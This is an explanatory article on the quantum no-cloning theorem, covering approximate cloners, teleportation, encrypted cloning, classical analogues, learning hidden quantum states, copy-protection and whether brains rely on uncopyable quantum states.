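Quantum theory allows a known state to be prepared many times. A laboratory that can make one qubit in the plus state can make a million of them, because the instructions are ordinary information. It can also estimate an unknown state if a source keeps producing qubits in that state. The no-cloning theorem applies to someone who has a single system and no instructions for preparing its state.

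Distinguishable states can also be copied, provided that the copyist knows which set they come from. Wootters and Zurek give the example of photons, whose polarisation can serve as a qubit. A copier for vertical and horizontal polarisations will fail on the two diagonal ones, and vice versa. The bits in an ordinary computer are distinguishable states. A charged memory cell is so different from an uncharged one that reading a cell distinguishes the two almost without error and leaves its state unchanged. Virtual machine snapshots depend on this.

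### How good an imperfect copy can be

Fidelity measures how close an imperfect copy is to the original state. It is the probability that the copy passes a test that the original would always pass. For the plus state, the test is to apply the Hadamard operation and check whether the result is 0. A perfect copy has fidelity 1, and a completely random qubit has fidelity ½.

The simplest method is to measure the qubit and build a new one to match the result. Suppose the measurement gives 0 with probability *p*. The copyist then builds a 0 with probability *p*, and it passes the test with probability *p*. The copyist builds a 1 with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes with probability 1 − *p*. The fidelity is therefore *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is perfect for the states 0 and 1 but no better than random for plus. If the original is equally likely to be any qubit state, *p* is equally likely to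 have any value from 0 to 1, and the average fidelity is 2/3. *Quantum Cloning without Interference* (2008) derives the same figure as the maximum for any copier that handles only the probabilities of 0 and 1, not the rest of the quantum state.

A quantum copier can do better by letting the original interact with a blank qubit and a third system, without measuring anything. Bužek and Hillery designed one in 1996 that produces two copies with fidelity 5/6 whatever the original state, and later proofs showed that no universal copier can exceed this fidelity. Each copy behaves as if it were the original state two-thirds of the time and a random qubit otherwise (2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 5/6). The original itself becomes one of the two imperfect copies.

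If someone copies 20 unrelated qubits one at a time in this way, each with a fidelity of 5/6, the chance that all 20 copies pass their tests is under 3 percent. For 100 qubits it is about one in 80 million. Copying also weakens entanglement. Yamaguchi, Rullkötter and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* that these copies can no longer exceed the classical limits that entangled particles exceed. In the two-player game that Aaronson describes, replacing one player's entangled qubit with such a copy cuts the advantage over guessing by a third. The winning rate falls from about 85 percent to about 74, below the classical maximum of 75.

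Other copiers make more accurate copies by using advance knowledge of the states, or by working only some of the time. No copier can be perfect for every state, and cryptographers rely on that. In a scheme that Bennett and Brassard devised in 1984, a sender transmits photons, each with one of four polarisations chosen at random (vertical, horizontal or either diagonal). An eavesdropper who copies the photons must disturb some of them, and the sender and receiver can detect this by comparing a sample of their results. Wootters and Zurek say that the best approximate copier is, in principle, one of the eavesdropper's best tools.

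### Teleportation moves a state without copying it

Teleportation transfers an unknown quantum state exactly from one place to another, destroying the original. The sender has a qubit with unknown amplitudes *a* and *b*. The sender and receiver share a pair of entangled qubits with equal amplitudes for "both 0" and "both 1".

The sender measures the unknown qubit and the sender's half of the pair together. This joint measurement determines whether the two qubits are alike or different, and whether the two possible combinations (00 and 11 if alike, 01 and 10 if different) are joined by a plus or a minus sign. It does not reveal the value of either qubit. Each of the four possible results has probability ¼, whatever *a* and *b* are.

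| Sender's result | Receiver's amplitudes for 0 and 1 | Correction by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Alike, plus | *a*, *b* | None |
| Alike, minus | *a*, −*b* | Reverse the sign of the amplitude for 1 |
| Different, plus | *b*, *a* | Swap the amplitudes |
| Different, minus | −*b*, *a* | Swap the amplitudes, then reverse the sign of the amplitude for 1 |

The sender reports the result in two ordinary bits, and the receiver makes the correction. The receiver's qubit now has the state that the sender's had. The measurement does no damage because the four results are equally likely for every state, so they reveal nothing about *a* and *b*. The sender's two qubits are left in a state that does not depend on *a* or *b*. Before the two bits arrive, the receiver's qubit has the density matrix of a random qubit, so the method does not allow signalling faster than light.

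A traveller whose quantum state mattered could therefore, in principle, reach Mars in this way. But the machines could not also keep the traveller at the departure end, or build two travellers on Mars.

### Encrypted clones

Yamaguchi and Kempf (2025), in *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned*, found a way to store an unknown qubit in many places at once, but only one of the stored versions can ever be read. They begin with *n* entangled pairs of qubits. One qubit of each pair, the signal qubit, will become an encrypted clone. The owner keeps the other, the noise qubit, as part of the key.

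The owner lets the unknown qubit interact with all the signal qubits at once. This puts the whole system in an equal superposition of four cases, one for each operation in the teleportation table (do nothing, reverse a sign, swap the amplitudes, or do both). In each case, the same operation has acted on the original and on every signal qubit. Any signal qubit alone looks completely random, but together with its noise qubit it holds a record of which operation acted.

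To decrypt, the owner applies a suitable operation to any one signal qubit and all the noise qubits. This has the same effect as swapping the original qubit with the chosen signal qubit, which then holds the original state exactly. The other signal qubits are again entangled only with their noise qubits and hold no trace of the original, so a second decryption would recover nothing. The owner can decrypt a different clone only by first reversing the first decryption.

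Yamaguchi and Kempf suggest keeping the clones on separate servers, so that the owner can recover the data even if all but one of the servers fail. But if the owner loses a noise qubit from the key, recovery also requires that qubit's partner signal qubit, and losing both makes recovery impossible. *Encrypted Cloning, Absolute Maximal Entanglement and Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) extends the method to systems with more than two levels and describes a protocol that works even if the owner loses the whole key.

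The method spreads the state so widely that it was unclear whether it would work on a real, noisy machine. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested it on IBM processors. They entangled a qubit with a partner, made encrypted clones of it, decrypted one clone, and measured the probability that this clone and the partner would pass a test for the original entangled state. A random pair passes a quarter of the time, and only an entangled pair can pass more than half the time. The probability stayed above half for up to seven clones, or up to 27 when they cloned the clones in turn. With 77 clones, which took all 154 available qubits, it was still above a quarter. The losses depended mainly on the number of steps the machine had to perform, not on the number of clones as such. These processors had no error correction, so less error-prone machines should do better.

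The University of Waterloo's *Scientists discover first method to safely back up quantum information*, a press release, describes this method as a workaround for the no-cloning theorem, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say that it refines our understanding of the theorem. The theorem still holds. Before decryption, none of the encrypted clones is even a statistical copy of the original, because each has the density matrix of a random qubit. After decryption, there is exactly one readable version. Yamaguchi and Kempf observe that the method can also serve as an error-correcting code. That description fits it better, because it protects a quantum state against loss but doesn't allow two processes to continue from that state.

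### Saving a quantum computer in mid-run

Engineers can start several virtual machines from one point in a run. Whether they can do the same with quantum computers depends on how the first computer reached that point.

Suppose a quantum computer starts with 100 qubits, all 0, and applies a fixed list of 1,000 operations. Its state may now involve 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to write down. But the list of operations is an ordinary text file, and a second quantum computer can follow it to reach the same state, apart from hardware errors. The result is an exact state copy, made by preparing the state again rather than copying it from the first machine. For the purposes of the no-cloning theorem, a state is known if someone has a recipe for preparing it, even if nobody could list its amplitudes.

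Measurements during the run make this harder. Suppose the program measures 20 qubits, each equally likely to give 0 or 1, and its later state depends on the results. The engineers know the results but cannot make the second machine's measurements match them. They may have to repeat the run until the same results recur, which would take about a million attempts on average. A fresh run is still a good statistical copy of the whole computation, but it doesn't continue the particular run that someone wanted to save.

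A rerun fails if a qubit came from outside with no recipe for preparing it, for example from another laboratory or from a natural process under study. The engineers can still pause the machine and resume it later, if its qubits last long enough. They can also move its unknown state to other hardware, by teleportation if necessary, which for virtual machines is called live migration. But they cannot clone the machine by starting two machines from that state.

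The same restriction once raised doubts that large quantum computers could work, because the simplest protection against errors is to keep spare copies. In 1995 Shor and Steane independently found codes that correct errors without copies. A simplified version stores a qubit with amplitudes *a* and *b* in three qubits, with amplitude *a* for "all 0" and *b* for "all 1". If one of the three flips, the machine can find it by checking which neighbours agree, without revealing whether any of them is 0 or 1. The three qubits are the entangled output of a copier built for 0 and 1, not copies of the original, and any one of them alone has lost the superposition. Full codes use more qubits and also correct sign errors.

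### Whether classical physics has a similar limit

In 2002 Daffertshofer, Plastino and Plastino proved a no-cloning theorem for classical physics. They showed that no classical process can copy an arbitrary probability distribution from one system to another while leaving the first undisturbed.

The proof closely follows the quantum one. The exact state of a classical system is a point in its phase space, whose coordinates are the position and momentum of every part. Someone who does not know the exact state can describe it by a probability distribution over these points. The overlap of two distributions is the square root of the product of their probabilities for each exact state, added up over all states. As the system evolves, the points move like an incompressible fluid, so this overlap never changes. When independent systems are put together, their overlaps multiply. Cloning therefore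 again requires the overlap *x* to satisfy *x* = *x*².

The overlap between a coin that lands heads one time in three and a fair coin is about 0.986 for one toss and about 0.971, its square, for two independent tosses. No machine can therefore turn one toss of a coin with unknown bias into two independent tosses with that bias, as expected, since one toss gives very little information about the bias. Yamano and Iguchi (2008), in *Classical no-cloning theorem under Liouville dynamics by non-Csiszár f-divergence*, set out the assumptions, including that the original and the copy end up statistically independent. A photocopier does not meet that condition, but its copies are still acceptable.

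Aaronson's answer to the classical theorem is that a classical random bit can be read and then copied. The coin has already landed heads or tails, and copying a process requires only that result, not the distribution it came from. An unknown qubit cannot be copied because reading it does not reveal a state that was already there.

Jennings and Leifer (2015), in *No Return to Classical Reality*, conclude that no-cloning "should not be considered an intrinsically quantum mechanical phenomenon". They compare a quantum state to a probability distribution rather than to the exact state of a classical system. They describe an imaginary classical world in which a particle sits in one of four cells, arranged two by two, and nobody can ever know more than one bit about its position. One can know that it is in the left column or that it is in the bottom row, but never both. These two states of knowledge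 have an overlap of ½ because they share one cell, so nobody in this world can clone them.

Their argument refutes the claim that no-cloning alone proves the world is not classical. But it needs a law of nature that hides which cell the particle is in, and ordinary classical physics has no such law. Without one, Aaronson's answer applies and a copyist can look in the box. Jennings and Leifer also agree that real quantum systems cannot all be like this box, because entangled particles violate limits that would hold for any hidden classical values acting only locally.

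Copying continuous quantities is also limited because no instrument starts in an exact state. If a pointer records a ball's position and the pointer's own starting position is slightly uncertain, the recorded position includes the pointer's uncertainty as well as the ball's. Kalev and Hen note that, for this reason, the classical theorem rules out even broadcasting once infinitely narrow distributions are excluded.

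Walker and Braunstein (2007), in *Classical broadcasting is possible with arbitrarily high fidelity and resolution*, replied that the error can be as small as one likes. If the ball's position is uncertain by 1 millimetre and the pointer's by 0.01 millimetres, the copy is uncertain by 1.00005 millimetres. *de Bruijn-type identity for systems with flux* (2013) objects that the copyist must fix the machine's resolution before seeing what it will copy, so any given machine will do badly with some distributions that are too narrow for it. This is a fair objection to using a single machine for all purposes, but a copyist who knows the precision needed can always build a machine that achieves it.

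Quantum theory does not allow the same improvement. A classical pointer can have both its position and momentum as well defined as its builder likes, but a quantum pointer with a very well-defined position has a very uncertain momentum. The interaction that records the ball's position passes this uncertainty on to the ball's momentum. Better equipment cannot raise the limit of 5/6 for qubits either.

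### Copying exact classical states

The 2002 theorem leaves open whether classical mechanics allows a machine to copy the exact state of any system. *Limitations on Cloning in Classical Mechanics* (Fenyes, 2010) showed that the answer depends on whether the process may include a machine. With only the original and the raw material for the copy, cloning is impossible because it would double a certain kind of area in phase space that classical mechanics preserves. Suppose the original could be in any of a small patch of states, while the raw material starts in one fixed state. Only the original contributes area before cloning, but both would contribute the same amount afterward.

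A machine can cancel the extra area by contributing a negative area. In Fenyes's example, the machine finishes with the same position as the original but the opposite momentum. To cancel the extra area completely, the machine's phase space must have at least as many dimensions as the object's, so a cloning machine has to be at least as complicated as the thing it clones. Fenyes illustrates the wider definition with a tower of wooden blocks. Nobody expects a second set of blocks to arrange itself into a matching tower. A machine with sensors and arms could build one, but its own state would change in the process. If it ran on a clock spring, for instance, the spring might unwind as the machine lifted the blocks.

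The quantum proof also included the machine's contribution, through the factor *m*, but cloning would have required *m* to be greater than 1, which is impossible for an overlap. The same wider definition therefore makes cloning possible in many classical systems but not in quantum ones.

Yao (2023), in *Phase spaces that cannot be cloned in classical mechanics*, added the requirement that cloning must happen through continuous motion, as real mechanical processes do. Under this condition, some classical systems cannot be cloned even with a machine, including a simple pendulum that can swing all the way round. As the original's starting angle is varied once round the full circle, the second pendulum's angle before cloning stays fixed, so it goes round zero times. Its angle after cloning must match the original's, so it goes round once. A continuous process cannot change the number of circuits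 from zero to one, because that number must be whole at every stage. The argument also rules out many approximate cloners, including all whose errors are small and smooth.

Yao admits that this is hard to reconcile with common sense, since an experimenter could seemingly measure a pendulum's position and momentum and then push a second pendulum into the same state. Yao leaves the conflict for future work on how classical measurement works. The argument depends on the complete circle of angles, so it does not rule out a copier that is allowed to fail near one particular angle, or one that only has to copy pendulums that never go over the top.

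It does not rule out digital copying either. Yao considers a coin that lies on a table showing heads or tails. Heads and tails are separate points in the coin's phase space, and a mathematical theorem guarantees that some classical process can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size. Such cases are common because friction makes most everyday objects lose energy and settle into one of a few resting positions before anyone tries to copy them.

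## When a hidden quantum state can be learned from what it does

The no-cloning theorem rules out copying a quantum state only when the state is unknown. Gidney's (2016) blog post *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* uses this limit to dispute the common claim that nobody could duplicate a mind that depended on quantum information. It argues that a hidden detail that never affected anything a person did could hardly be essential to who that person is. If the detail does affect behaviour, some measurement result must depend on it, and each such result reveals a little about it. Someone who can record all the results may eventually learn enough to copy the state.

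### A secret state on someone else's computer

Suppose Alice keeps some qubits in a secret state on a quantum computer that belongs to Eve. Alice has to ask Eve to apply each operation or make each measurement. Eve does exactly what Alice asks and nothing else, but she writes down every operation and result. In Gidney's argument, Alice's qubits stand for the quantum part of a mind, and her requests stand for the mind's normal working.

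Eve learns nothing from the operations alone, because an unknown state is still unknown after a known operation, but she does learn something from the measurements. Suppose Alice has one qubit in the minus state, with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. She asks Eve to reverse the sign of the second amplitude and then measure the qubit, and the result is 0. Eve now knows that the qubit is in the state 0 and can prepare as many more qubits in that state as she likes.

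This is consistent with the no-cloning theorem because Eve copied a later state, which she knew by then. She never had a copy of the minus state, which no longer exists. She also did not disturb anything, because the measurement was part of Alice's own program and would have destroyed the original amplitudes on any computer.

### Learning about a qubit that nobody measures directly

Alice can hide more with two qubits by having only the second one, the probe, measured. She sets the probe to 0 and has Eve flip it if the hidden qubit is 1, which entangles the two. She then has Eve rotate the probe part of the way towards the opposite value and measure it. Suppose that, after this rotation, the probe's result would match the hidden qubit 80 percent of the time if the hidden qubit were definitely 0 or definitely 1. Alice repeats these steps many times.

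The hidden qubit starts in the plus state, so the odds of 0 to 1 are even. A probe result of 0 is four times as likely if the hidden qubit is 0 than if it is 1, so it moves the odds to 4:1. A second 0 moves them to 16:1. A result of 1 divides the odds by four, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s. These odds describe a change in the qubit itself, unlike the odds on a covered coin. After the first 0, the sizes of the qubit's amplitudes are about 0.89 and 0.45, whose squares are the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

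The two results tend not to keep cancelling out, because the qubit's new state affects the next result. At odds of 4:1, the probe gives another 0 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. The further the odds have moved, the more likely they are to keep moving the same way.

| Lead of 0s over 1s | Odds of 0 to 1 | Chance that the next result is 0 | Chance of ever returning to even odds |
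|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:1 | 68% | 40% |
| 2 | 16:1 | 76% | 12% |
| 3 | 64:1 | 79% | 3% |
| 5 | 1,024:1 | 80% | 0.2% |

The same happens in the other direction if the 1s get ahead. After 20 measurements the lead is typically about 12, which gives odds of about 17 million to one. The qubit is then almost exactly in state 0 or state 1, and Eve knows which.

Eve learns nothing from a measurement that is right 50 percent of the time, because each result is equally likely whether the hidden qubit is 0 or 1. The odds stay the same however often Alice repeats the measurement. A measurement that is right only 20 percent of the time is as useful as one that is right 80 percent of the time, because Eve can read each result as its opposite.

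Eve does not need to know the starting odds. Suppose she assumes they are even when they are really 1:9. Once the 0s are five ahead, she calculates odds of 1,024:1, while the true odds are 1,024:9, or about 114:1. Her odds are still nine times too high, but she now gives the state 0 a probability of 99.9 percent, which is close to the correct 99.1 percent.

### When the method works in general

For a larger system, Gidney proposes that Eve keep a density matrix on an ordinary computer, starting with one that represents complete ignorance of the hidden state. She applies each of Alice's operations to the matrix and updates it after each measurement to fit the result. Once the matrix is close to describing one definite state, she can use it to prepare copies of that state.

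*Purification of quantum trajectories*, by Maassen and Kümmerer, had already proved the main mathematical fact behind this. If someone repeats a measurement on a finite quantum system and records every result, the density matrix almost always approaches a single definite state, unless the system has "dark" subspaces, which are sets of states from which no information leaks out. *Asymptotic Purification of Quantum Trajectories under Random Generalized Measurements*, by Ekblad, Moreno-Nadales and colleagues (2024), extended the result to measurements that vary randomly from step to step, which is closer to Alice's changing requests.

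Eve also needs her estimate to approach the true state reasonably fast. In *The rate of purification of quantum trajectories*, Bompais, Amini and colleagues (2026) proved that, without dark subspaces, the average error shrinks exponentially from any starting guess that does not exclude the true state, including complete ignorance. Under their formula for a single qubit, each step in the example multiplies the average remaining uncertainty, on the measure they use, by √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so it falls by a fifth. With a 50 percent reliable measurement, the factor is 1 and the uncertainty never falls.

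### What can stop Eve

Some details may never affect a measurement. Eve cannot learn these, and she does not need them for a statistical copy. But she may not be able to tell whether any relevant details are left. No general method can determine whether a program will ever use a particular qubit, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is provably unsolvable and asks whether any given program will eventually stop. Gidney suggests that, in practice, anything still unmeasured after a month probably has little effect on who someone is.

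But a month may be far too short to learn the whole state. In *Dynamical purification phase transitions induced by quantum measurements*, Gullans and Huse (2019) simulated chains of up to 512 qubits. They applied layers of random operations to neighbouring pairs, and after each layer every qubit had a fixed chance of being measured. The time needed to learn the state grew with the logarithm of the number of qubits when that chance was above about 16 percent, and exponentially when it was below. If every ten extra qubits doubled the time, for example, a thousand extra qubits would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰.

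The wait is so long because the operations spread information across many qubits, as error-correcting codes do, so measuring single qubits reveals very little of it. In *Learnability transitions in monitored quantum dynamics via eavesdropper's classical shadows*, Ippoliti and Khemani (2023) studied an eavesdropper who sees only the measurement results and wants to learn about the system's initial state. The difficulty of her task changes at the same critical rate of measurement. She needs many runs from the same initial state, which someone copying one particular mind would not have.

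Eve can make good predictions long before she knows the exact state. If she starts out knowing nothing about 50 qubits, her density matrix gives every possible sequence of results at least 1/2⁵⁰ of its true probability, however long the sequence is. This limits how many bad forecasts she can make on average. For example, she can give a probability of 50 percent to a result whose true probability is 80 percent no more than about 180 times on average. Her density matrix could therefore serve as a good statistical copy while much of the exact state remained hidden, although she could not know when the remaining bad forecasts would come.

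Fresh entanglement with outside systems removes this guarantee. Gidney imagines brains that exchange a few thousand entangled pairs of qubits whenever they meet. At the next meeting, each proves its identity by predicting what the other will find when it measures a particular qubit. Eve could not give a copy the same entanglement, because a qubit fully entangled with one partner cannot be entangled with another. Each meeting would also add new unknown qubits, so her density matrix might never settle. She could avoid the problem only if the other brains ran on her computer too.

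The calculation is a further obstacle, because a density matrix for *n* qubits has 4ⁿ entries and each operation can change all of them. Ten qubits need about a million entries, 40 need about 10²⁴, and 100 need about 10⁶⁰. Eve would have far less to calculate if the qubits fell into small groups that she could track separately. Gidney suspects that no efficient method exists for the general case but does not prove it.

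### Getting the mind onto the machine

The argument assumes that the mind already runs on a quantum computer that the copier controls. Gidney's procedure starts by scanning the brain and moving its quantum information into the machine. Quantum theory permits this, for instance by teleportation, but nobody knows how to find every relevant qubit in living tissue and transfer it before its surroundings disturb it. Nobody knows how to find out exactly which operations the brain performs on its qubits either, and Eve would need to know that too.

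Watching an ordinary brain from outside would not be enough to learn its hidden quantum state. Warm tissue constantly passes information to its surroundings, where nobody records it, and Bompais and colleagues note that when records are imperfect, the density matrix typically does not settle on a definite state. The argument is a good reply to the claim that the no-cloning theorem alone makes a quantum mind uncopyable, but it provides no practical way to copy a biological brain, whether or not brains depend on such states.

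### Programs that can be used but not copied

Quantum copy-protection is an attempt to build a device that keeps acting on the world without becoming copyable, which seems difficult given Gidney's argument. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) imagines a program sold as a quantum state. The buyer can run it on any input as often as they like, but cannot efficiently produce a second working program. Like Eve, the buyer has full control of the machine and sees every result.

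Such a program can survive being used because its answers are almost certain. A measurement that has one particular result with probability close to 1 barely changes the state, and the owner can restore the state almost completely. The result also gives little information about the state, because many different quantum states could encode the same program and give the same answers. Alice's hidden qubit was exposed because the results depended on its state.

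A program can't be protected from copying if its answers reveal enough to reproduce what it does. If a program multiplies its input by a secret number, for example, one run reveals the number, and the buyer can write an ordinary program that does the same. Aaronson therefore excludes programs that a quantum computer can efficiently learn from their inputs and outputs. A password checker is a better candidate, because almost every guess gets the answer "no". A mind could not be protected this way if someone could learn to reproduce its responses by questioning it.

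Copy-protection also cannot withstand unlimited computing power. A pirate with enough time could try one quantum state after another until one worked as the program. This state would give the same answers as the original, making it a statistical copy but not an exact state copy. All proofs of copy-protection therefore assume either that certain calculations are hard, or that everyone has access to an "oracle", an imaginary black box that people can use but not open.

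Aaronson proved that, with a suitable quantum oracle, every family of programs that cannot be learned efficiently can be copy-protected. His proof covered only pirates who tried to more than double their number of programs. Without an oracle, the result cannot be so general. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) reports that Ananth and La Placa found some contrived programs that cannot be protected even though they are unlearnable. According to *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020), that finding depends on two widely studied cryptographic assumptions.

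### The newest results

*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026) provides the broadest protection so far without an oracle. The protection is tested with a game in which a pirate receives one protected program and divides it in any way between two users, who cannot communicate afterwards. Each user then receives a challenge. The protection holds if the chance that both answer correctly is at most negligibly higher than the chance a user without the program could achieve by guessing.

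In most earlier proofs without an oracle, the two users received unrelated challenges. Behera and colleagues allow both to receive the same challenge, as pirates would if a television company broadcast one encrypted programme to all its subscribers. Their proof covers password checkers and programs that compare a calculation's result with a secret value, as well as all "puncturable" programs, which can be altered to hide the answer to one chosen input while working normally on the rest. They assume that software can be scrambled so well that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from, and that certain systems of equations with small random errors are hard to solve, even for quantum computers.

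The core of the proof is a limit on sharing a special kind of quantum state. Whoever holds the whole state can always answer a certain yes-or-no question about it correctly. If a pirate divides a 20-qubit state between two users, the chance that both answer correctly is at most about 50.07 percent. They could reach 50 percent just by agreeing on a guess in advance.

A message that only has to be read once can be protected without assuming any limit on the copier's computing power. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) hide a single bit in *n* qubits. The key specifies which qubits to ignore and which of three kinds of measurement to make on each of the others. The bit is 0 if the number of 1s among the results is even, and 1 if it is odd. A copier without the key has to divide the qubits between two readers, who then both receive the key. With 20 qubits,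 the chance that both read the bit correctly is at most about 50.05 percent. A known attack on a simpler version, with only two kinds of measurement and no ignored qubits, lets both readers succeed about 85 percent of the time. Ananth and colleagues checked their main proofs by computer.

*More is Less* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that buying many identical protected programs need not help a pirate learn the quantum state inside them. In the paper's model, each program contains the same random state of *n* qubits, and a quantum oracle checks whether a state is genuine. Making one more copy of the state takes on the order of 2^(n/2) uses of the oracle, unless the pirate already has about 2ⁿ copies. For 100 qubits, that means about 10¹⁵ uses of the oracle or about 10³⁰ copies. Some other designs are much weaker. In one quantum money scheme, a counterfeiter can learn how to make more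 banknotes from a number of identical ones roughly proportional to *n*.

*Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography* (Cakan, 2026) shows that, with a suitable oracle, copy-protected decryption keys can exist even if ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solution can be written as ordinary data and checked by a quantum computer. Most familiar cryptography would then be impossible, because a computer could quickly find any key that it could recognise as correct. Copy-protected keys remain possible because they are quantum states, which no string of ordinary data can replace.

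## Whether the brain's workings depend on states that cannot be copied

Quantum theory governs the atoms in a brain, but it also governs those in a memory chip, whose data is easy to copy. The no-cloning theorem would prevent copying a brain only if the brain kept quantum states intact long enough to use them. Random quantum events might instead simply influence what a person does. A copy could then make different choices from the original, but the theorem would not prevent anyone from making the copy. Working out how detailed a record of the brain a copy requires is a separate problem, and it would be hard even if every relevant process were classical.

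### Why decoherence makes copying possible

Decoherence is the loss of visible superposition when a system's surroundings in effect record its state. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The path of the first water molecule to bounce off the grain depends on where the grain is, so the molecule and the grain become entangled. The density matrix of the grain alone then loses the off-diagonal entries that described the superposition, and becomes the matrix of a grain that is in one place or the other, with certain probabilities.

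If the surroundings of a qubit in the plus state record whether it is 0 or 1, its density matrix becomes that of a qubit prepared as 0 or 1 by coin toss. The possible states now commute, so someone can measure the qubit and duplicate the result without disturbing it more than the surroundings already have. The brain can therefore hold something uncopyable only if its superpositions last long enough for some process to use them.

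A process can run for a long time with little friction and still lose its superpositions almost at once. Each water molecule that hits a grain carries away a tiny fraction of the grain's momentum but nearly all the information about its position, so decoherence is much faster than friction for anything much larger than an atom. Tegmark suspects that people who believe the brain contains well-isolated quantum systems have confused decoherence with friction.

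### How long a firing neuron could stay in superposition

The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 0.07 volts negative compared with the outside. When the cell fires, channels in its membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the inside briefly becomes about 0.03 volts positive. Tegmark calculates that about a million ions cross the membrane of a typical long nerve fibre when it fires. If the cell were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be in a superposition of two places about 10 nanometres apart.

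The particles that collide with the ions have wavelengths of about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision can distinguish the two places. One ion alone would keep its superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision with any one of them destroys the superposition, so it would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neural events take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Even if the estimate were too short by a factor of a trillion, the superposition would still disappear 100,000 times too soon to affect the fastest of these events.

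Tegmark adds that an undiscovered quantum system in the brain could not make conscious experience a quantum process. To affect experience, the system would have to interact with neurons, which constantly decohere, and that interaction would make it decohere too. This argument does not settle whether the brain can be copied, because a long-lived quantum store in the brain might affect neurons only slightly and occasionally, like the hidden qubit in Gidney's thought experiment. The neurons would be classical, but nobody could copy the store until its effects had revealed enough about it.

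### The Penrose–Hameroff theory

The best-known proposal for quantum processing in the brain is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose argues that human understanding, for instance of mathematical truths, includes something that no computation can reproduce. He thinks it may come from the collapse of quantum states, which he believes gravity causes. According to Orch OR, this collapse happens in microtubules, hollow tubes made of the protein tubulin that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding.

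According to the theory, many tubulin proteins enter a joint superposition of two shapes. The two shapes arrange the proteins' mass slightly differently, so each bends space and time differently. Penrose proposes that such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself, sooner if more mass is involved, and that each collapse produces a moment of experience. Ordinary quantum theory has no such collapse. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experiment has ruled out a related model by the physicist Lajos Diósi, in which collapsing systems emit radiation. Penrose's version predicts no radiation, so the experiment did not rule it out.

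Orch OR requires a superposition to last until gravity collapses it, so decoherence must not destroy it first. Tegmark calculated a lifetime of about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, using a model in which an electrical disturbance travels along the tube and is in two places at once. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that Orch OR doesn't use such disturbances, or superpositions of whole neurons. In their version, the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only about a nucleus's width apart, some ten million times less than the 24 nanometres that Tegmark used. The estimated lifetime is inversely proportional to this distance, so it rises by the same factor. They also changed the formula to allow for the way nearby ions and water weaken electrical forces.

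| Superposition | Estimate by | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron both firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| An electrical disturbance at two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Tubulin proteins in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, protected by ordered water in a protein gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The reply shows that the figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds does not apply to Orch OR as its supporters describe it, but the replacement figures are weak. Hagan and colleagues acknowledge that their longer lifetime violates the original formula's assumption that an ion barely moves while coherence lasts. That assumption is reasonable for 10⁻¹³ seconds but not for 10⁻⁵ seconds. They also object that the original formula wrongly gives longer lifetimes at higher temperatures, but their revised formula does too.

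The tiny separation, the width of a nucleus, is doubtful too. Hagan and colleagues take it from a calculation in which a change of shape moves a protein's mass by about a tenth of a subunit's radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. Surrounding particles would respond to that full movement. Using 0.2 nanometres as the separation in the revised formula gives a time of less than a billionth of a second.

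Orch OR also needs a very large superposition. Hagan and colleagues calculate that gravity would take 500 milliseconds to collapse a superposition of a billion tubulins, which would span about a thousand neurons if a tenth of each neuron's tubulin takes part. In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a later version that needs coherence for only 10⁻⁷ seconds, but across about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

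The later version gains little if the surroundings disturb each protein independently, because a state a million times larger then loses coherence a million times sooner. For a billion proteins to stay in a joint superposition for half a second, each one alone would have to stay coherent for about 500 million seconds, or 16 years. The theory therefore needs a way to protect the proteins collectively. Hagan and colleagues suggest that energy from the cell's metabolism could maintain the ordered state, much as a power supply maintains the light in a laser. Nobody has directly measured how long coherence lasts in an intact microtubule, as Echternach (2026) acknowledges in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a paper sympathetic to the theory.

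### What the microtubule experiments measured

*A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) makes the most confident recent case for Orch OR, starting with anaesthesia. Wiest's laboratory found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. The difference was large, at 1.9 standard deviations. Ma and Wang report that another group found similar effects in mice with other drugs.

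These results suggest that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules, but they do not show that it disturbs a quantum state. Cells also use microtubules to carry materials to their synapses, the junctions between neurons, so isoflurane might act by disrupting this transport. Wiest replies that isoflurane's known effects on synapses do not appear to involve microtubules. That counts against this classical explanation, but it is not direct evidence for a quantum one.

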